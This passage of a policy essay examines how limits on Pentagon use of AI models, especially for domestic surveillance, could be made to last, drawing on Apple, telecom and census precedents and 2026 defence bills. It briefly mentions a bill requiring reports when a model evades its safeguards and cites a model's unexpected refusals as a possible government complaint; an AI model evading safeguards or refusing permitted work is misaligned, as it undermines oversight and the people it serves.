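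Apple's control was unusually strong. An iPhone accepts system software only if it carries Apple's digital signature, so having the phone was not enough for the FBI. A developer that leaves its model on a military network has no comparable control over it. Apple also had far less to lose as a government supplier, because it makes most of its money from the public, and many of its customers like a company that protects their phones. The case is most relevant to an order that the Pentagon threatened but never issued under the Defense Production Act, which might have made Anthropic's engineers train a different model. A developer facing such an order could use Apple's arguments, but they remain mostly untested.

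### The telephone companies after September 11

After the 2001 attacks, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency to collect Americans' international communications, and records of their calls, without the court orders that federal law normally required. AT&T and other companies gave the agency access. The limit here was a statute, which the companies had a duty to follow even if the president asked them not to.

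Qwest, which served much of the western United States, reportedly refused. According to a 2006 USA Today report, its lawyers wanted the agency to go to the surveillance court first, and the agency suggested that Qwest might lose future classified work if it refused. Verizon and BellSouth disputed the report's claims about them, which the newspaper later said it could not confirm. Qwest's former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, claimed that the government took contracts away in retaliation. He made this claim while defending himself against insider trading charges, and a jury convicted him, so the claim needs more support than he gave it.

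The New York Times revealed the warrantless wiretapping in December 2005, after holding the story for more than a year at the White House's request. Customers filed about 40 lawsuits. Federal law sets minimum damages of $1,000 for each person whose records a company unlawfully discloses, so a company with 50 million customers could have owed $50 billion. No government contract is worth that much to a telephone company, so the threat of damages should have been a strong reason to obey the law.

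In July 2008, Congress passed the FISA Amendments Act, which required courts to dismiss a customer's lawsuit against a company if the attorney general certified that the company had received written assurances that the president had authorised the surveillance programme and that it was lawful. A judge dismissed the cases in 2009. The act also let the government continue much of its surveillance of foreigners' communications under looser court supervision. Congress cancelled the customers' claims without compensating them, whereas the seller in Schelling's house sale had to pay the third party to cancel the bet.

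The agency collected call records of the telephone companies' own customers, who could sue or switch to Qwest. People in a database that an AI model searches usually have no relationship with the model's developer and may never learn which model was used. Qwest's refusal also withheld records of calls between two Qwest customers, which the government couldn't easily get elsewhere. An AI developer with close rivals can seldom withhold something the government can't easily get from another company.

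### What decided the outcomes

| | Microsoft | Execution drugs | Apple | Telephone companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could the company withhold its product? | Yes, it ran the servers | Partly, because middlemen could resell | Yes, only Apple could sign the software | Yes, each for its own network |
| What did the government use instead? | Reportedly Amazon's cloud | Small pharmacies, other drugs, gas and guns | A hacking contractor | The companies that complied |
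| What did publicity do? | Made Microsoft act | Drove suppliers out, then states hid them | Brought Apple support | Led to lawsuits after four years |
| Did the industry stand together? | No | Almost entirely | Mostly | No |
| Whom did lawmakers back? | No legislature stepped in | US states backed executions, the EU restricted exports | Neither side | The government and the companies that had complied |
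| How long did refusal hold the government up? | Days, if at all | More than ten years in some states | About six weeks | Unknown for Qwest's customers, not at all for others |

The availability of substitutes explains most of the last row. Apple controlled its product much more tightly than the drug makers controlled theirs, but the FBI needed only one contractor that could get into the phone without Apple's help. The drug makers caused longer delays because nearly all of them refused to supply executions, so states had to find a hidden supplier or a new method and then defend it in court. Even so, the drug makers could not stop executions altogether.

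Press exposure seems to have been necessary in Microsoft's case, since the company's first review found nothing. But exposure works only if someone is willing and able to act on it. Microsoft had a rule to enforce, and its staff and investors were demanding that it do so. The telephone companies had already complied, and their customers' only remedy depended on Congress. These four cases probably make publicity look more effective than it is, since there may be others in which a company gave in and no reporter found out.

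No American legislature protected these companies' limits the way Congress protected businesses' copies of census forms in 1962. State lawmakers passed secrecy laws to get around the drug makers' limits, and Congress helped the companies that had cooperated with the government. After Apple refused to unlock data, two senators published a draft bill to make companies do so on a court's order. It did not pass, so Apple could still refuse the next time the government asked.

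The companies that refused most openly also had little to lose. Microsoft gave up part of its business with one foreign ministry, and Pfizer gave up a handful of sales. Qwest had classified contracts with its own government, so its position was much closer to that of an AI developer dealing with the Pentagon, and its larger competitors had already agreed to the government's request.

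## What would make limits on government use of AI last?

Many of the strongest rules on census confidentiality were adopted only after confidentiality had failed. Congress protected companies' copies of their census forms after the Supreme Court ruled that they weren't confidential. The Census Bureau stopped making sensitive tables for police and intelligence agencies after an employee had sent some out. Very similar gaps exist in the sale of AI models, and developers and lawmakers have a chance to close them before they lead to similar failures.

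### What carries over from the census

The law once protected the census forms held by the Census Bureau but not the copies that companies kept. A developer has the same problem when an agency gets its model through an integrator such as Palantir, because the developer's contract does not bind the agency. Congress solved the census problem by protecting the copies. The equivalent for AI would be a usage limit that must be included in every contract through which the model is supplied. Government contracts already contain "flow-down" clauses, which a main contractor must pass on to its subcontractors. But those clauses bind suppliers to the government's terms, while a usage limit would have to bind the agency to the developer's terms. An integrator that wants to keep the agency happy has little reason to insist on such a limit.

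The Census Bureau's tables of Arab Americans named nobody, so they were legal under Title 13. A model's answers can likewise comply with the wording of a limit while defeating its purpose. If a contract forbade using a model to identify or track individual Americans, an office could still ask it to estimate how many people without legal status live on each block of a city, and then send officers to the top 40 blocks. Or the office could ask the model to rank phones by how suspicious their movements are, and use another program to match the phones to their owners. In both cases, the model itself would have identified nobody. The Census Bureau eventually addressed this problem by considering who wanted a table and what it was about, as well as whether it named anyone.

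In 1942 Congress suspended census confidentiality for the war, even for answers people had already given. A president who wants to override a usage limit may not need Congress, because the Defense Production Act is already law. Its reach is uncertain, but even a doubtful emergency power helps the government in a negotiation, since the company has to obey or go to court. The government can also move faster this way. Hegseth gave Anthropic a three-day deadline, whereas supporters of wartime census sharing needed more than two years to get their change through Congress.

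### Where the comparison breaks down

The Census Bureau can keep its promise by doing nothing, while a developer that has delivered its model must discover a forbidden use and then act against it.

The Census Bureau also had no competitors when it refused the FBI in 1947, so the FBI could not get the same answers from a rival. AI developers have never had that advantage, and the Bureau's is shrinking because data brokers and other agencies now hold much of the information the census collects. The Bureau can also cite a statute with prison terms, while a developer has only a contract that its customer can decline to renew.

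A developer has some advantages over the Census Bureau. Roosevelt could force a census director into retirement, but no president can replace the head of a private company. A company can also sue the government, which an office inside the Commerce Department can hardly do. The Bureau loses control of census answers once another agency has copied them, whereas a government customer has to return to some developer for each better model. These advantages are greatest before a sale or renewal, so a developer should settle its limits then.

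### Limits written into law

A statute would fix more of these weaknesses than a developer's contract could. It would bind every supplier, so the Pentagon could not escape a limit by switching companies. It could also cover models that the government builds or runs itself, and it would address Hegseth's complaint about unelected executives.

Someone has to be able to enforce the limits. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and rights groups who brought it could not show that the government had listened to them. People profiled by a secret AI system would face the same difficulty. Congress could reduce it by making agencies tell people afterwards that they had been profiled, or by giving an outside auditor the right to go to court.

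The Senate Armed Services Committee put a limit on domestic surveillance into its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, the annual bill that sets Pentagon policy. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee largely followed a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. It also added substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, and the Republican majority accepted the result.

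Senators Coons and Reed proposed to stop the Pentagon from using AI for "warrantless monitoring, tracking, profiling, or targeting" of people in the United States, according to a summary from Coons' office, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (2026). The committee's text, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), bans the same four activities "regardless of the origin of the data used", so it covers bought data. But it exempts "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law", which makes it much closer to a clause that allows any lawful use than to the ban on using AI to monitor people in the country described in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026).

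The exemption would probably let the office with location records for two million phones go ahead once its lawyers approved. The text has one advantage over OpenAI's contract: it covers everyone in the country, including foreign visitors, though it would not cover an American student in Cairo.

Other Democrats proposed firmer wording. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would restrict AI monitoring inside the country unless the Pentagon had an individual legal basis for it, according to Congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026). This is a strong requirement because no lawyer could write two million individual justifications, but the bill allows temporary waivers. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would prohibit using AI for mass domestic surveillance, according to her office's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill To Regulate The Pentagon’s Use* (2026).

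Senator Adam Schiff's bill also covers mass surveillance, according to *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026). The bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), has unusually detailed rules for weapons. It would make a named commander accountable for each engagement and require records good enough for a later review. The Pentagon would have to stop using any system that the secretary could not certify, yet the same passage calls for the secretary's justification, if there is one, for continuing to use it. Kelly's bill is called the Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act, according to *Senators push new human-control rules for military AI* (AI Brief, 2026). The Arms Control Association judged the committee's text less specific about domestic surveillance than the other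 Democratic senators' proposals.

The House Armed Services Committee's version would extend the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to AI that helps plan operations and choose targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The provision would regulate models that run far from any weapon, which OpenAI's cloud-only rule does not do, but it would not address surveillance.

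These proposals offer little to a supplier that refuses the Pentagon's terms. Coons and Reed criticised the Pentagon's attempts to "blacklist and discriminate against certain AI companies" in the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026), but neither that release nor their summary lists a measure to prevent this. The committee's list of prohibitions restricts the secretary's use of AI but not his treatment of companies. A section on GenAI.mil has one modest safeguard, which would require the Pentagon to explain to Congress within 30 days why it had dropped a model from its plans for the platform. The Slotkin, Schiff, Kelly and Gillibrand bills also deal with how the Pentagon uses AI, according to descriptions by their sponsors and others.

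In October, Gillibrand and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced an oversight bill that applies to the suppliers. Companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more would have to tell the Pentagon who can access their models' weights and when a model has evaded its safeguards (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). They would also have to report security incidents within 72 hours and certify at least every 90 days that their information was still correct. These are sensible demands, and the Senate committee's draft contains similar ones. But suppliers would learn nothing about how the Pentagon uses their models, and Vincent mentions no provision on domestic surveillance or retaliation.

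Congress had not settled the final defence bill by late October. On July 14 the Senate voted 50 to 46 to take up its version, short of the 60 votes needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee, when Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the two in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) shows that the two chambers were reconciling their versions by early October. On October 22 the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include limits on military AI in the final text, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

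### Should the law be the only limit?

Some people think Congress alone should set these limits and suppliers should follow whatever it decides. One bill's sponsor admitted that there was "really no law" on military AI and blamed Congress, saying "That's on us, on a bipartisan basis" (The Independent, *One of the lawmakers in illegal orders video introduces bill*). Laws apply to every supplier, and voters can punish the legislators who wrote them. Company limits vary, are often in secret contracts, and may change when a new chief executive takes over. They may also delay legislation, because Congress has less reason to act if it believes the companies have dealt with surveillance.

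The objection to relying on Congress is that it is slow even when it agrees that a subject is important. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, one of the government's main surveillance powers, lapsed on June 12 after repeated deadlock over renewing it. Much of the government had wanted it renewed. In the same month, Trump needed only a signature to replace a Biden-era directive on national security AI that had centred on civil rights and privacy.

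Deadlock in Congress makes a statutory limit hard to pass, but also hard to repeal. Two parties can agree on a contract in a day and drop it just as quickly. It therefore makes sense to use contracts until Congress acts and to rely on the statute afterwards.

Limits on weapons may also need an end point. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it would be hard to loosen restrictions in time as AI improves. The Coons–Reed bill would require human oversight and a manual override only "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold", according to Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026). A limit on surveillance should have no such end point, because a more reliable model makes surveillance more effective.

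### Freezing the rules at signing

A contract can refer to the law as it stood on the day of signing, as OpenAI says its contract does. This protects a limit against new presidential orders and Pentagon directives. Schiff's bill would similarly require weapons to follow the Pentagon's AI ethics principles "as in effect on January 1, 2025". The Pentagon would also have to publish any revision at least 30 days before it took effect.

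Freezing the current rules in a contract does not help where they are already too weak, as they are on location data that the government buys. A freeze could also exclude later protections, so the contract should say that new rules can tighten a limit but never loosen it. The protection also ends when the contract does, and Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was for only two years.

Courts can hold the government to this kind of bargain, but the remedy may be worth little to an AI developer. In the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising them favourable accounting rules. Congress abolished those rules in 1989. It was free to change the law, but the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Winstar* (1996) that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages. The savings banks lost money when the rules changed, but a developer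 would lose almost nothing if the Pentagon broke a contract by using its model to spy on other people, so its ordinary damages would be close to zero.

### The same terms for every supplier

If all developers insisted on the same limit, the Pentagon could not get around it by changing suppliers. The developers could agree on one among themselves, but that could be illegal. In 1983, lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C., agreed to take no new cases until the city raised their fees, and in 1990 the Supreme Court ruled that this was an unlawful boycott. In 1978 the Court had refused to let an engineering society defend its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that bidding endangered public safety. AI developers would not be fixing prices, so a judge might be more lenient with them. But the Justice Department, which enforces antitrust law, is part of the government they would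 be boycotting.

Senators Schiff and Banks proposed an amendment on collaboration over AI security risks, printed in the Congressional Record, that opens by defining the antitrust laws. This suggests that some senators see those laws as an obstacle to cooperation, at least on security. Companies can already lobby together without much antitrust risk, as they did over GSA's draft clause. OpenAI used another lawful route when it asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every developer. With that approach, though, the customer chooses the common terms, which may be equally loose for everyone.

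Congress may make it easier for the Pentagon to switch AI suppliers. The committee's draft would direct the Pentagon to prefer technology from several vendors and to make sure it can move its data and models between them without unreasonable barriers. This is good purchasing practice, but it would make it easier for the Pentagon to avoid a developer's limits by switching to another vendor, which strengthens the case for putting limits in a statute.

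### Auditors with clearances

An auditor could find out things a developer cannot, such as where an office got its data and whether a human really checked a list of targets. The auditor would need a security clearance, access to the logs and the right to question staff. Unlike a developer's on-site engineers, auditors would not depend on the goodwill of the people they inspect.

Auditors should examine whole projects, because single requests reveal little. Suppose a department runs 1,000 AI projects and 20 of them break a limit. An auditor who inspects 100 at random has about an 88 percent chance of finding at least one violation. If only one project breaks the limit, the chance falls to 10 percent. Random audits are therefore likely to reveal a widespread practice but will probably miss a single secret programme. They also depend on the department giving the auditors a complete list of its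 projects.

The Pentagon's inspector general could do this work but is vulnerable to political pressure. Trump dismissed the previous one and more than a dozen other inspectors general in January 2025. The defence secretary can also stop the inspector general's investigations on national security grounds, but Congress must be told. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, is better protected because the president cannot dismiss its head, who serves a 15-year term.

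The bills rely more on the Pentagon examining itself. In the Senate committee's draft, the department's privacy director would assess the riskier AI systems, and its testing office would check that they worked. The Arms Control Association points out that the Pentagon has proposed cutting the testing office's budget by two-thirds.

Reporting to Congress also does not guarantee that the public finds out. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that the government had a secret interpretation of the Patriot Act that would anger Americans, but secrecy rules stopped him from explaining it. The public learned what he meant two years later, from Edward Snowden's leaks. Auditors should therefore publish at least the number of violations they find, which would reveal little about any operation.

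### Penalties and protection for individuals

A law on AI could apply the prison terms that protect census answers to any official who knowingly orders a forbidden use. An analyst who received such an order would then have the same grounds to refuse as a census clerk.

The law would have the same weakness, since the Justice Department chooses whom to prosecute and a president can pardon federal crimes. An official could also argue in court that he had relied on a legal opinion approving the project. Vague rules might lead careful officials to avoid useful, lawful work while reckless ones took the risk. Prison is suitable only for clear violations, such as profiling a named American without a required court order.

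Congress also has milder ways than prosecution to put pressure on officials. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, notes that the Senate's bill restricts officials' travel until they meet certain objectives. A secretary might, for example, finish an overdue audit report sooner so that he can fly to a summit.

Whistleblowers need protection from dismissal and someone they can lawfully tell. Federal law already protects many employees of defence contractors who report illegal conduct connected with a contract. But if the Pentagon breaks a developer's usage limit without breaking any law, an engineer who reports it may not be protected. The Senate committee would let military operators raise concerns "without fear of reprisal", but only about the reliability of weapons and the design of their controls. That protection should also cover concerns about surveillance and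 extend to the developer's staff. An agency could still withdraw a whistleblower's security clearance on a pretext, so someone outside the agency should review such decisions.

### Keeping the service running during a dispute

The military's fear of losing a system mid-operation predates its dispute with Anthropic. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* describes an earlier defence bill that appeared to reject companies hoping to own a missile defence system and license it to the Pentagon. Critics had worried that contractors could shut such systems off for arbitrary reasons.

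A developer could address this fear by guaranteeing service for a fixed period after any disagreement, perhaps the 180 days that the Pentagon gave itself to replace Claude. Anthropic would give up very little by promising this on classified networks, where it says it cannot switch anything off. OpenAI would give up more, because it runs its own service and names termination as its remedy for a breach.

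A guarantee of continued service alone would let the Pentagon carry on with a forbidden project for six months while the lawyers argued. If every disputed project had to stop at once, a mistaken complaint could endanger soldiers. A reasonable compromise is to keep the service running, pause only the disputed project, and let a judge or auditor decide quickly. The pause would need an exception for immediate danger to life, which officials would be tempted to use often. They should have to sign for each use so that an auditor can count them.

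### A limit on domestic surveillance, drafted and tested

Many of these ideas fit into a short rule. Suppose Congress passed the following and required every AI contract to repeat it:

1. The Pentagon may not use AI to follow, profile or search for people in the United States, or Americans anywhere, unless they agree or a court has approved it for each person.
2. This includes information that the Pentagon bought, or collected while looking for somebody else.
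3. The rule binds every contractor and agency that uses the system or receives its results.
4. Later orders may tighten this rule but not loosen it. Congress may suspend it only by naming it, and for no more than 90 days at a time.
5. Cleared auditors who work for Congress may inspect any project, and must publish the number of violations each year.
6. During a dispute the supplier keeps its service running. The disputed project stops until a judge rules, within 14 days, unless a senior official certifies in writing that lives are in immediate danger.
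7. The government may buy from whom it likes, but may not punish a supplier for upholding this rule.

The rule protects everyone in the city, so it would stop the office with two million phones even if the office said it was looking only for foreigners. But an office hunting for a foreign agent would have to name a suspect to a judge before searching, so it might miss an agent whom nobody yet suspected. If that risk seems too high, the rule could let a court approve a narrow search of a larger group, but that exception would weaken the rule.

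This rule would not have stopped a Congress determined to pass the 1942 repeal, because one Congress cannot bind the next. Members knew they were taking back a promise, so having to name the rule would hardly have embarrassed them. The 90-day limit would have made Congress vote again about twenty times before the wartime exception lapsed in 1947. Morgenthau requested names 16 months after the exception began, so he could have done so only if Congress had already renewed it several times. But the army removed most Japanese Americans from the West Coast within about five months, and few members of Congress would have voted against renewal that early.

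Clause 4 would work better against a president than against a future Congress. Government lawyers have long presumed that a general law does not override the specific protection for census answers, and a court could likewise presume that the Defense Production Act does not override Clause 4. The best defence against a future Congress is to keep less data that could be handed over. The German constitutional court required statisticians to remove names as early as possible, and an eighth clause could require the Pentagon to delete personal records and profiles when a project ends.

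The draft rule would not have applied to the tables of 2002 and 2003, because it covers only the Pentagon. The customs service, which belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, wanted those tables to find out where Arab Americans lived. The Senate committee's text would not have applied either, since it restricts only the defence secretary. The rule should begin "No federal agency", but that would make it far harder to pass, because it would also bind the FBI and the immigration authorities.

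Even then, it is unclear whether counting people of Iraqi origin in each ZIP code is a "search for people". A test of purpose would not have helped much, because the Census Bureau asked what the tables were for only after it had sent them. It would be better to add a rule whose conditions a clerk can check. For example, the rule could require an auditor to approve any AI-made table or map that shows ethnicity, religion or legal status for an area smaller than a state, if it is for police, immigration, intelligence or military use. An auditor would then have had to review both tables. The rule still could not stop an official from making the same tables by hand from public figures.

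In 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that officials normally reserve for companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). If the rule proposed here had been in force, a contract for "all lawful uses" would have excluded mass surveillance, which would have settled half of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The company would still have refused to allow fully autonomous weapons, and clause 7 would not have protected it, because the clause covers only suppliers that uphold this rule. Clause 7 should cover any limit that a supplier disclosed before the sale.

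Hegseth could also have given a different reason for the designation, such as Claude's unexpected refusals or the risk in future updates. The D.C. Circuit accepted reasons of this kind. To prevent officials from substituting such a reason, the law would have to require the government to prove that it would have excluded the supplier anyway, as Judge Lin required. Congress would also have to amend FASCSA to say that an openly stated restriction is not "manipulation".

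With those changes, the Pentagon could still have cancelled Anthropic's contract and bought from OpenAI. Anthropic would have lost the contract but not the much larger sums it feared losing through the designation.
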